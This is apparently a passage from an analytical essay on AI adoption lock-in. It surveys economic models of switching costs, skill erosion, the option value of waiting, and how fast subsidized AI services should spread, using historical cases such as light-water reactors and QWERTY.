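A central order to stop using the faulty agent on a given day would break this deadlock, since neither department could then wait for the other. A large user can also break it by leaving first, because its departure changes what others gain by following. Running two agents side by side also helps. But users have more reason to stay if those who leave would scatter among several incompatible rivals, so an order to withdraw works better if it names a replacement or requires the rivals to be compatible.

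Farrell and Saloner also found that when one group has already committed to a technology, people who choose later may move to a new one too readily, because they ignore what the first group loses. In a rollback, well-staffed ministries might leave quickly while residents who find change difficult stay behind, with a service that fewer offices support.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's lock-in to people who delegate their thinking to AI. Delegating makes sense for each person, but as more people do it without checking the results, their shared standards of knowledge decline. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by continuing whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all stopped. This is harder to solve than the problem of the two departments, which only need to agree on a date because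 each wants to move if the other does. People in a prisoner's dilemma would return to unchecked delegation even after agreeing to stop, so Hila looks to institutional rules and professional standards to keep them from doing so. The argument is theoretical, and Hila allows that people change their habits when an AI makes too many errors.

### Sponsors and constituencies

Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody has a reason to promote them. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro added *sponsors*, owners who stand to profit from a technology's later success and will pay to spread it early. They found that when only one of two competing technologies has a sponsor, the sponsored one can win even if it is worse. When both have sponsors, the one that will be better in the future has an advantage, because its owner can afford to charge less at first.

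Competition between AI companies resembles the case with two sponsors, which gives some hope that a better or safer product can win users by subsidizing adoption. The choice between AI and unaided work is different because OpenAI and Google can give away a year of their services in the hope of future income, but no company will pay people to keep writing their own letters or pay a tax office to keep its paper forms. Any sponsor of unaided work would have to be a government or an employer.

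Governments have their own reasons to continue a subsidy. The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea of increasing returns to public programmes, where it is called *policy feedback*. A policy creates groups with a stake in it, which changes the politics of its survival. Politicians, who face an election within a few years, have little to gain from a reform that hurts now and brings benefits later.

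South Korea's plan to give each of its three teams 10 billion won in 2027 shows how the pressure could arise. If a fault cost every resident 1,000 won, the total would be 51 billion won, well above the 30 billion paid to the teams. But few residents would attend a meeting over 1,000 won, while each team would send someone to defend its 10 billion.

Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* describes the energy system as a fully developed case of lock-in. Technologies develop alongside the institutions that build, regulate and use them. They reinforce each other and can keep out alternatives for long periods, even after those alternatives have proved better. Subsidized AI has had little time to form such ties. Korea's president could still question making the service free just before its launch, which would have been much harder if ten million people had already been using it. Policy feedback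 can also undermine a programme, since a bad enough scandal creates organized opponents.

### Light-water reactors

The best historical example of publicly backed lock-in is the light-water reactor, which cools its core with ordinary water. Engineers had other designs, cooled by gas or built around heavy water. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Light-water reactors took over instead, and they still make up most reactors under construction.

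In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) uses the theory of increasing returns to explain why light-water reactors became dominant. The US Navy chose the design early, for submarines, and paid for a great deal of development. This gave light water a long head start when electricity companies began to want reactors, and by the time other designs were ready, it was too well established to displace. The Navy had not intended to determine which design the world's power stations would use. In the worked example, its spending corresponds to a subsidy to A that lasted until the lead passed 20.

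The manufacturers then added a discount of their own. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) describes how two companies lost heavily on 14 plants they sold on turnkey terms, under which the buyer paid for a finished plant. The low prices led many electricity companies to underestimate what a nuclear plant cost, and they then ordered others without turnkey protection. Reliable cost figures for the early commercial plants became available only after customers had ordered most of today's plants.

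Here the discount misled people about the product, an effect that neither Arthur's model nor the simple two-period switching-cost model includes. Adopters in Arthur's model know exactly what they are getting, and customers in the two-period model lose nothing overall by paying less now and more later. The electricity companies mistook an introductory price for a real one. A ministry that plans its staffing around a free AI agent could make the same mistake.

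The light-water example has weaknesses. Cowan reports that light water was widely considered inferior, but the alternatives never had the same money or experience, so nobody can know how good they would have become. Reactors also run for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months, which gives customers frequent chances to choose again. Finally, the lock-in was to one type of reactor, so a government stuck with light water could still give up nuclear power altogether.

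### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists disagree about how often lock-in happens, and their main example has been the typewriter keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that the typing bars would jam less often, and the Remington factory produced about a thousand machines with this layout. Employers bought them, typists learned on them and teachers taught the layout, so other manufacturers copied it. The layout is still used, although the jamming problem disappeared long ago.

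Paul David made the QWERTY case famous in 1985. He argued that small accidents, such as a QWERTY user winning a well-publicized typing contest, had tipped the market. As Puffert explains, David identified three conditions for lock-in: the parts of a system have to fit together, costs fall as more people use it, and investments are hard to reverse. Typists' skills had to match their keyboards, each new QWERTY typist made the layout more useful to employers, and typists did not want to retrain. An AI agent with many connected offices meets the first condition. It meets the third only to the extent that users cannot export what they have built up.

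Liebowitz and Margolis reply that both the contests and the market were competitive, so QWERTY probably suited the typists of the time. They doubt that it is much worse than its rivals, and if a better layout appeared only later, they don't think the earlier adoption of QWERTY was a market failure.

Farrell and Klemperer get around part of this disagreement by looking at new typists, who have no old habits to unlearn. Suppose QWERTY makes typing 5% less efficient, and a typist spends a fifth of the working day typing. Learning QWERTY then costs about 1% of earnings. Since nearly every beginner still learns it, being able to use other people's keyboards must be worth at least that much to them. The calculation depends on the 5% figure, which the critics dispute. But it shows that a small benefit from conformity could be enough to keep a slightly worse standard in place, even in a task that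 people mostly do at their own desks.

The critics' more lasting contribution was to ask what kind of mistake lock-in is supposed to be. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

| Degree | What happened | Was there an avoidable error? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early events decided the outcome, but nothing better was lost | No |
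| Second | People regret the outcome, but could not have known better when they chose | No |
| Third | A better outcome was available and people knew enough to reach it | Yes |

Only third-degree path dependence is a problem for standard economics. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it is common, because somebody can usually make money by organizing a worthwhile change.

In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David objects that this ties the concept too closely to waste. A path-dependent process can lead to a good result, and markets can fail without path dependence. If he is right, the critics may show that QWERTY slows typists very little without refuting Arthur's mechanism. The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what, as Lewin, who largely sympathizes with the critics, discusses in his review of the dispute. Demonstrating a third-degree error means showing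 that a better keyboard, reactor or AI agent would have succeeded if history had gone differently.

### Which degree would a harmful AI agent be?

If Korea's three services are equally good and one attracts most of the users because it opened a week earlier, that would be first-degree path dependence, which is not a concern. Dependence on a harmful agent is at least second-degree. Whether it is third-degree depends on what officials knew when they chose the agent and what leaving would cost once they discovered the harm.

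If the fault causes a harm of 12, the user with v = 4 and s = 10 would lose more by leaving (v + s = 14), so staying is the less bad option. If nobody could have found the fault beforehand, this is second-degree path dependence, in which people wish they had chosen differently but have no reason to change now. Continued use of a harmful product is therefore not proof of an error.

The lock-in becomes third-degree if the fault also costs other people 5. The total harm is then 17, which exceeds the 14 it costs to leave, but the user stays because their own harm is only 12. The lock-in is also third-degree if moving everyone together would cut each person's switching cost from 10 to 5. Leaving would then cost each user 9 and avoid a harm of 12, but a user who leaves alone still faces a cost of 14.

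Liebowitz and Margolis would expect somebody to collect that gain of 3. They may well be right about a change of supplier, since a rival can offer to move everybody's records for free. Their argument is much weaker for technology withdrawal. Unaided work has no sponsor, so nobody earns anything by organizing a return to it.

The keyboard dispute is about whether a market corrects its own mistakes. In a subsidized public AI programme, officials choose the price, the timing and often the suppliers, so they may be responsible for the mistake.

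Officials may have been unable to foresee a particular fault, but they know from the start that new software has faults. Suppose that keeping a trained fallback team would have cost each user 1 and cut the switching cost from 10 to 3. Leaving would then have cost 7 when a harm of 12 appeared. Choosing the agent would still be a second-degree mistake, but failing to keep the team would be a third-degree one if officials had good reason at the outset to think a serious fault was likely enough to justify the expense.

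## Models of skill loss and the return to unassisted work

The longer people use AI, the more they usually have to relearn when they give it up. The economic models above treat the cost of leaving as fixed, but in several models from 2026 it grows as skills fade. The 2026 models mainly cover technology withdrawal, where lost skill matters most.

### A switching cost that grows with use

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a large group of people who all do the same task, such as writing reports. Each person works either with or without AI and has a skill s between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full expert. Unaided work is worth s, while AI-assisted work is worth b regardless of skill. A period of low AI prices counts as a rise in b because it makes using AI more worthwhile.

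Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI:

- without AI, ds/dt = λ_H × (1 − s)
- with AI, ds/dt = −λ_A × s

Here λ_H is the speed of relearning and λ_A is the speed of erosion. Both are 0.2 by default, and the unit of time is the average gap between the times a person reconsiders how to work. If people reconsider about once a week, as in Lambiotte's illustration, an expert who starts using AI loses half their skill in three and a half weeks.

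On each of these occasions, a person looks at one randomly chosen peer. If the peer works the other way, the person copies them with probability:

½ + 0.4 × (peer's earnings − own earnings)

A peer who earns 0.5 more therefore has a 70% chance of being copied, and one who earns 0.5 less has a 30% chance. People look only at what the peer earns now, so a dependent worker who earns 0.6 with AI may copy an expert who earns 1 and then discover that their own unaided work is worth almost nothing.

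### Two different thresholds

When everyone is an expert and one person tries AI, that person earns b while the others earn 1, so AI use spreads only if b is above 1. Skill loss doesn't affect this threshold because nobody has lost any skill yet.

Suppose everyone has relied on AI for so long that no skill is left, and one person stops. This holdout earns almost nothing at first. Their skill grows week by week, but they may go back to AI before it has grown much. Unaided work spreads only if each holdout wins over more than one other person, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds b. At the default rates, that average is about 0.32.

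If b, the worth of AI, is between 0.32 and 1, the group stays in its current state. At 0.6, for example, a group of experts would not adopt AI, but a dependent group would keep using it. Without skill loss, both thresholds would be 1.

The lower threshold depends on how fast people relearn. Doubling that speed raises it from 0.32 to 0.49, so a dependent group would give up AI sooner as its value fell. The speed of erosion doesn't affect this threshold, because a holdout starts from zero whether the skill disappeared in a month or a year, but it does affect how easily a group becomes dependent. With b at 0.6, skills already adjusted to people's habits and the default rate of erosion, the tipping point is 59% of people using AI. It falls to 48% if skills fade twice as fast and rises to 71% if they fade half as fast. Retraining therefore helps people return to unassisted work, and tools that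 keep their users practising help prevent dependence.

These thresholds apply when people change only by copying others. If 2% of decisions are random instead, some people always work the other way, and others can copy them. The range in which both states last then narrows to between 0.48 and 0.82.

### How long a discount has to last

Lambiotte simulated a temporary discount on AI among 10,000 people who made 2% of their decisions at random. AI was initially worth 0.6, and few people used it. The discount raised its value to 1.2 for a limited time, after which the value fell back to 0.6. When the discount lasted 15 time units, people returned to unaided work in all 20 runs. When it lasted 16 units, they stayed with AI in 30% of runs, and at 17 units they stayed with it in every run.

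The critical duration, D*, is therefore about 16 units. Lambiotte varied the speed of erosion and fitted a formula to the results, in which λ_R is how often people reconsider:

D* ≈ 9.1 + 1.4 × λ_R / λ_A

At the default rates, λ_R / λ_A is 5 and the formula gives a critical duration of 16.1 time units, or about 16 weeks if decisions are weekly. The first term may reflect the time AI use takes to spread from its few early users, and the second the time skills take to fade, though the fit cannot distinguish the two effects. When only 0.5% of decisions were random, AI use had fewer early users to spread from, and the critical duration rose to about 24 weeks.

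By this estimate, the free year of ChatGPT in Malta or India would be more than long enough to create lasting dependence. But the estimate assumes that a skill halves in three and a half weeks, which is very fast. If it took three months to halve, Lambiotte's formula would give about 35 weeks, still less than a year. In Caosun and Aral's *The Augmentation Trap* (2026), which models how much AI an employer should have a worker use, skills take about 2.3 years to halve. The formula would then give almost five years, although that is far outside the range he fitted. A free year might therefore create lasting dependence for some tasks but not others.

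A subsidy causes dependence that would not otherwise have happened only if the discount is large enough and AI's value at its normal price falls within a certain range. When 2% of decisions are random, that range is 0.48 to 0.82. People adopt AI worth 0.9 even without a discount, so a subsidy only makes them adopt it sooner. If AI is normally worth 0.4, they return to unaided work after the subsidy ends. As AI improves, more tasks will pass the upper threshold, above which people adopt AI without a subsidy and find it harder to return to unaided work later.

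A safety fault can be treated as a reduction in b, the value of AI to each user. For a dependent group to return to unaided work, the fault has to reduce b by more than 0.12 if b starts at 0.6, or by more than 0.32 if it starts at 0.8. Harm to other people again doesn't affect the decision. Even when a fault is large enough, people may take a long time to stop using AI. In one simulation, b fell steadily from 1.2 to 0.1 over about two years of weekly decisions, and half the people were still using AI when b had dropped to 0.19.

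### Who still has the skill

Two groups with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. Lambiotte ran simulations in which 70% of people used AI at the start, b was 0.6, and each person had either full skill or none. The group was equally likely to end up with or without AI when:

share of non-users with skill ≈ 1.13 − 0.80 × share of AI users with skill

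In an office of 1,000 people, 700 would use AI and 300 would not. If half of the AI users still had the skill, the office would need about 219 skilled non-users for an even chance of returning to unaided work. If only a quarter of the AI users had it, the office would need about 279 for the same chance. That is 60 more skilled non-users to make up for 175 fewer skilled AI users. A skilled non-user therefore counts about 2.9 times as much as a skilled AI user, whose skill keeps fading until they stop using AI.

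These simulations give a good reason to keep some staff who always work without AI, and to be wary of relying on average test scores. Average skill at the start correctly predicted the outcome of 86% of the runs, while a method that tracked each group's average skill and how widely skill varied among non-users got 97% right. The ratio of 2.9 is specific to these simulations and rises when skills fade faster.

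### What could make the loss harder to reverse

A month before Lambiotte, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, published a closely related model that also includes *crowding*. AI-assisted work loses value as more people use the same tools, because their reports and designs look alike. Lambiotte adds this effect in a later version too. Crowding discourages AI use, so lock-in happens only when the effect of skill loss is stronger. If random changes are rare, the condition is roughly:

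(1 − η) / (1 + ρ) > c

Here η is the lowest level to which an AI user's skill can fall, and c is how much value AI loses when everybody uses it. The ratio ρ is high when people keep to one way of working for much longer than their skills take to change. If c is 0.25 and ρ is 1, lock-in is possible only if AI users can lose more than half their skill.

Long-lasting habits make dependence easier to reverse because people who work without AI have time to become and remain experts. However, the group may split into experts and people with hardly any skill. When ρ was about 1, both states could last only while AI was worth between 0.79 and 0.96. A simpler calculation that gave everyone the average skill put the range at 0.33 to 0.92. Frigerio and colleagues also found that more varied AI output makes returning to unaided work harder because it reduces crowding. In their example, people returned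 only when AI's value fell to 0.65, instead of 0.79, while the threshold for adopting AI hardly changed.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people need some skill to learn more, so somebody with almost none left learns very slowly at first. By their equation, a person with no skill who gives up AI takes six to seven times as long to regain half their skill as under Lambiotte's rule with the same basic learning speed. In this model, people delegate when AI is better than they are. Even a poor AI is better than somebody with no skill, so a fully dependent group stays dependent however bad the AI becomes.

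Park and colleagues also describe a threshold in AI's ability, at about 85% of expert level. In their simulations, people's average skill falls from 0.59 at that point to 0.16 when AI reaches 90%. By their benchmark measure, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023. They caution that benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real work, and treat the threshold as a hypothesis.

Their most alarming claim is that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. At the learning rate they fitted to school mathematics scores, regaining half the skill would take about 350 years, if the rate is annual. The fitted rate may describe slow changes in national averages, but it is a poor guide to how fast people relearn, since children who start with no mathematics learn a good deal of it in ten years.

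People who never had the skill are a more serious problem. Nobody retires in Lambiotte's model, and it represents newcomers only through random decisions. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models a single user and finds that prior training makes a large difference. On a scale from 0 (AI is never available) to 1 (it is always available), a well-trained person stays competent up to about 0.87, while someone who never learned the task becomes dependent above about 0.38. A tax office that gives everyone the same access to AI might therefore have experienced clerks who can work without it and new ones who can't. As the experienced clerks retire, the office loses the people who could most easily return to unassisted work. Training gives less protection when users cannot work out how a tool reaches its answers. Krakauer's example is satellite navigation, which gives a driver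 less to learn from than a map does.

In some of Park and colleagues' simulations, 2% of people leave at each step and newcomers start with the group's average skill, so each generation starts with less skill than the last. When newcomers always start with a skill of 0.5 instead, skill still declines, but more slowly. Good schooling would delay the decline, but newcomers would also need practice at work.

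### Does foresight help?

People in Lambiotte's model become trapped partly because they copy whatever yields the most today and don't look ahead. At the default rate, the losses from relearning are fairly small. If a worker with no skill left gives up AI worth 0.6 a week, their unaided work is worth more than that in less than five weeks, and they have made up the earlier losses after a little over 11 weeks. A worker who planned even a few months ahead would stop using AI, and a regulator who ordered everyone to stop would soon leave them better off.

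But if skills recovered more slowly, with the 2.3-year half-life, the worker would need about three years to match the AI and more than seven to make up the losses, and few workers or governments would wait that long.

Caosun and Aral assume perfect foresight and still find that people may adopt AI that lowers their output in the long run. In their model, somebody chooses the share u of a worker's tasks to do with AI. If the worker's skill is S, output is:

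(1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

The first part is unaided work. In the second, α is what AI contributes regardless of who uses it, β is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill, and γ reflects people's tendency to delegate the easiest tasks first. Suppose α, β, γ and the worker's full skill are all 1, and the worker values output a year from now about 10% less than output today. The best choice is to use AI for an eighth of the work. Output rises at once from 1 to 1.11, then slowly falls to 0.98 as skill declines. It stays above its original level for nearly seven years, then remains slightly below it. Because the gains come first, a well-informed worker would still choose to use AI this much.

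In this model, the outcome counts as a trap only if it leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime than having no AI. Workers who foresee the skill loss and choose for themselves never fall into the trap, because they could always refuse AI. A manager with the same foresight who expects to leave in three years may choose more AI, because the manager won't bear the long-term loss. In one example, the manager uses AI for 26% of the work, while a worker planning ten years ahead would choose 14%. The manager gets most of the early gains, and the worker is left with the lost skill. An official who launches a free AI agent shortly before an election is in a similar position to the manager.

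In the model, skill always recovers when AI use stops, so withdrawal is slow but not impossible. But some workers may never choose to stop. Where AI mostly replaces skill, experienced workers have little use for it and keep improving, while beginners rely on it and lose the skill they had. In one example, the two groups divide at a skill level of one third of a worker's full potential.

Hila's delegation-verification model, described earlier as a prisoner's dilemma, gives another reason why people may foresee a decline in quality and delegate anyway. It redefines Arthur's payoff as the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes, plus a benefit from doing what others do. Leaving out that benefit, suppose careful work has a quality of 8 and takes an effort of 4, for a payoff of 2, while unchecked AI work has a quality of 6 and takes an effort of 1, for a payoff of 6. If errors spread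 and the quality of AI work falls to 3, its payoff is 3, which is still higher than that of careful work. However, Hila thinks a minority may keep checking their work, and they could be valuable in a later withdrawal.

### Assumptions and data

Lambiotte's main model gives a novice and an expert the same value from AI. In many jobs an expert gets more from it, for instance by noticing a wrong figure in a draft. To test the effect of this, Lambiotte added part of the user's skill to the value of AI-assisted work in a version of the model with some crowding and random decisions. The range of b in which both states can last was 0.24 wide when none of the user's skill counted, 0.14 when a fifth did, and 0.05 when two-fifths did. Lock-in is therefore more likely where AI does the whole job, as an agent might when filing a routine application, than where people use their own knowledge to improve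 its work.

Lambiotte's model has no employers or regulators. That may suit residents who choose freely whether to use a public AI agent, but a clerk usually can't stop using the office's software just because a colleague is doing well without it. An employer can also pay for retraining or set aside days for unaided practice. Park and colleagues simulated such practice, setting the AI's ability at 90% of expert level. One day in five without AI raised average skill by 92%, from 0.16 to 0.31, and two days in five raised it to 0.53. A level of 0.31 is still less than a third of full skill, probably too little for a ministry that needs to switch its AI off.

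Most of the numbers in these models are illustrative:

| Model | What comes from data | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Lambiotte | Nothing | All rates and payoffs |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Nothing fitted, though earlier studies suggest skills halve in weeks to months | Payoffs, crowding and how often people switch |
| Caosun and Aral | Nothing fitted | Productivity, learning speed and planning horizons |
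| Park and colleagues | Rates of forgetting, and a learning rate from school test scores | How people decide to delegate |
| Krakauer | How fast unused skills fade, from a review of 53 studies | The exact thresholds |
| Hila | Nothing | The whole payoff structure |

Park and colleagues' fits are weaker evidence than they appear. They estimated each of four rates of forgetting from a single observed decline, and a model with one adjustable rate can match any single decline. Their larger test used 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fitted those scores closely, but the test omitted the part of the model in which people decide how much to delegate, which is necessary for lock-in. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not yet a threshold or two stable states.

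Krakauer suggests testing this more directly by increasing the same people's access to a tool and then reducing it again. If these models are right, people who became dependent as access increased should remain dependent when access returns to the level at which they used to manage alone.

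## Models of adoption while harms are still unknown

A government that gives AI away has to commit before anyone knows what faults the AI has. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this problem, which researchers call *Collingridge's dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

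*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today anyone can see the damage, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, a quality he called *corrigibility*. He did not expect better forecasting to help. Genus and Stirling take his work to imply that governments should avoid heavily subsidizing a favoured technology and should keep alternatives alive. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Economists deal with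 this by assuming a probability of harm and a cost of leaving, then working out whether to adopt now or wait.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Much of this economics began with decisions about whether to preserve forests. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public woodland. He proved that planners make too many irreversible decisions if they replace the uncertain future value of the trees with an average and compare that with the value of the road. This is true even of planners who don't mind risk. Because the road can still be built later but the same woodland can't be restored, leaving the trees standing preserves the chance to act on whatever people learn in the meantime. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who reached a similar result the same year, called the value of that chance *quasi-option value*.

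Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea for business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory today is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait, even though building now would make money on average. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost year of sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the forest and factory models are mathematically equivalent.

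The OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that delay is valuable only if people learn from it. The value of waiting may also be modest. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, it mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

### Adopt now or wait?

Suppose an AI service gives each user a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The service has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case using it in the second period does damage of 100. Whether it is harmful becomes known just before the second period begins. An adopter can then leave at a loss of K, which covers the switching costs and lost skills described earlier.

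Staying with a harmful service means a loss of 90 (the benefit of 10 minus the damage of 100), so the adopter leaves if K is below 90. Adopting now is therefore worth:

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × min(K, 90) = 18 − 0.2 × min(K, 90)

Somebody who waits gets nothing in the first period and then adopts only if the service is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. But this assumes that people will learn whether the service is harmful even if nobody uses it. If only use reveals the harm, a society that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Adopting then would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, so nobody would adopt, and waiting would be worth 0.

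| Cost of leaving (K) | Adopt now | Wait, if the harm becomes known anyway | Wait, if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 90 or more | 0 | 8 | 0 |

If the harm would become known even without use, waiting is better once K exceeds 50. Waiting gives up a benefit of 10 to avoid a 20% chance of incurring K, which is an expected loss of 10 when K is 50. If the chance of harm were only 5%, adopting now would be better for any K, because an adopter could lose at most 90, and 5% of 90 is 4.5, less than the benefit of 10. If only use reveals the harm, adopting now is better for any K below 90.

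Suppose that K is 40 without a subsidy, so that people should adopt now. A subsidy makes the service free, people use it for more of their errands, and the local office closes its counter. If K rises to 60 as a result, adopting is worth only 6 and waiting becomes the better choice. But if the taxpayer-funded subsidy is worth 3 to each user, their own payoff is 9 and they adopt anyway. The increase in K lowers the value of adopting by 4 per user on average, so the subsidy has to produce more than 4 in extra benefits to be worthwhile. It might, since people who use a service more usually get more out of it.

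If the harm can be discovered only by using the AI, the same subsidy does not change the decision to adopt. The value of adopting falls from 10 to 6 but is still higher than the value of waiting.

### How slowly should AI spread?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or AI, which improves faster. AI may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, the sectors using AI will want to return to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being unable to. Their example is secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear they harm learning. People learn about the risk as time passes, however few sectors use AI, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

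A sector should adopt AI only if:

extra output from AI > μ × λ × η × (lifetime cost of being stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that AI is the disastrous kind, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike. In the main example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The best policy is to start with the safest sectors, go slowly, and speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

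In the model, a better technology spreads more slowly because the damage grows along with AI's capabilities. By its formula, if the most dangerous sector were locked into AI from the outset, it would lose about 336 times its initial annual output in the slower-growth case and 2,050 times in the faster one.

The result depends heavily on irreversibility. If η were zero, every sector would adopt AI as soon as it was better than the old technology. Cutting η from 50% to 25% would bring full adoption forward by nine or ten years in the slower-growth case. A government that wants people to benefit from AI soon therefore has a good reason to make the technology easy to abandon.

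I would not read much into the 40 and 60 years themselves. In the example, AI starts out no better than the old technology, so nothing is lost by delaying adoption at first, whereas people already find AI useful. The model also doesn't let a stuck sector shut down, although it may be destroying five times what it produces and real governments would presumably close it. The figure of 2,050 is so large partly because AI's growth rate in that case, 3.8%, is very close to the model's 4% discount rate. Where the damage is smaller than AI's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption.

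The paper's argument about policy is stronger. Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt AI too early. The paper considers taxing AI use and temporarily banning it in the most dangerous sectors. If the damage in one sector would be four times its output and firms would bear half of it, the right tax in the slower-growth case would start at 71% of what AI produces there. A subsidy encourages firms to adopt AI even earlier, and this is most misguided where AI is hardest to stop using.

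### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that people learn about harms merely as time passes. He calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning through use, where the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of people using AI. Some effects appear only when people change their behaviour. A school trial, for instance, might show that AI makes homework harder to assess but miss the new ways of learning that pupils develop over several years.

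Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if harmful, does damage of 40 in each. If nobody could learn whether it was harmful, adopting it would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm was below 25%. If the first period reveals any harm and society can then stop using AI without loss, the limit rises to 40%, ignoring any discount for the future. At a probability of 35%, society expects to lose 4 in the first period but has a 65% chance of gaining 10 in the second, an expected gain of 6.5.

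When nobody can leave, the best choice is often partial adoption. At a probability of 20%, a planner who couldn't learn would give AI to everyone, but one who learns through use should start with two-thirds of the population. At 28%, the planner should start with 43% instead of nobody. Gans summarizes how the possibility of learning changes the best speed of adoption, where an optimist is someone who would adopt AI even without learning anything more:

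| How people learn | If they can leave | If they can't leave |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| Without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Learning about AI's harms through use is a good reason to adopt it quickly when people can later stop using it. A subsidy that makes stopping harder undermines this reason for subsidizing adoption.

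Economists had this disagreement about land long before AI. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that the case for some development is stronger if only development reveals its consequences, but they think whether this is true has to be checked each time. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's plants for medical uses without clearing it. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses genetically modified organisms to illustrate the opposite situation, where only an irreversible commitment produces the information and the argument for caution can disappear.

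Some faults in AI are easier to find before launch than others. Security testers can find out in advance whether an agent follows instructions hidden in an email. It is much harder to test in advance whether people with poor reading skills will notice that an agent has applied for the wrong benefit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both ways of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how fast to scale up a technology that it can't later scale back. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about the harm. They show that no rule gives society a better guarantee than a cap on how far the technology can scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The guarantee still holds if the company goes more slowly than the cap, because this preserves the chance to stop.

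The model also allows for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology. Lost skill is probably one of these. Enrolling ten million people in the first month would quickly expose a rare software fault, but it would not show what five years of reliance does to them. If the main worry is dependence, the hope of finding harms sooner through wide use is therefore a poor reason to hurry adoption.

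### What delay costs

In the two-period example, the service is harmless four times out of five, and each person who waits gives up a benefit of 10. Some of these losses are permanent. For example, a family may miss the deadline for a payment it was owed because the agent that would have told them about it launched too late. Gans cites several studies in which AI raised productivity most among workers with less skill or experience, so delay may hurt those workers more than others.

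Withholding a subsidy doesn't stop adoption. People who can afford AI buy it, and others use weaker free versions or go without. Unequal access is bad in itself, and it distorts what everyone learns about the risks. If most heavy users are well-paid office workers, a fault that mainly affects pensioners may stay hidden for years. A subsidy can bring in people the market leaves out.

Information about harm also benefits people who did nothing to produce it. Suppose people can discover the harm only by using the service, and K is 60. Adopting first is worth 6, while waiting to decide until others have tried it is worth 8. Everyone would prefer to wait, but if everyone does, nobody learns anything and they all get 0. Paying the first users slightly more than 2 each would make adopting first the better choice. Gans notes that countries also tend to experiment too little, since each can learn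 from what the others try.

This is a good argument for subsidizing early use. It doesn't require the government to subsidize everyone.

### Would a smaller subsidy reveal the same faults?

Fisher and Hanemann ask how much development is needed to produce the information. With AI, that depends largely on how rare the fault is. The table gives the number of cases that each group of users could expect in a year, with the chance of at least one:

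| Users harmed per year | 50,000 users | 5 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 cases (99%) | 500 cases (almost certain) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 cases (5%) | 5 cases (99%) |

A pilot with 50,000 people would probably encounter the more common fault but miss the rarer one. For the common fault, having a hundred times as many users would mostly mean harming more people. Researchers also have to notice a case before anyone can learn from it, so a small group that they watch closely is more useful than a large one that they don't.

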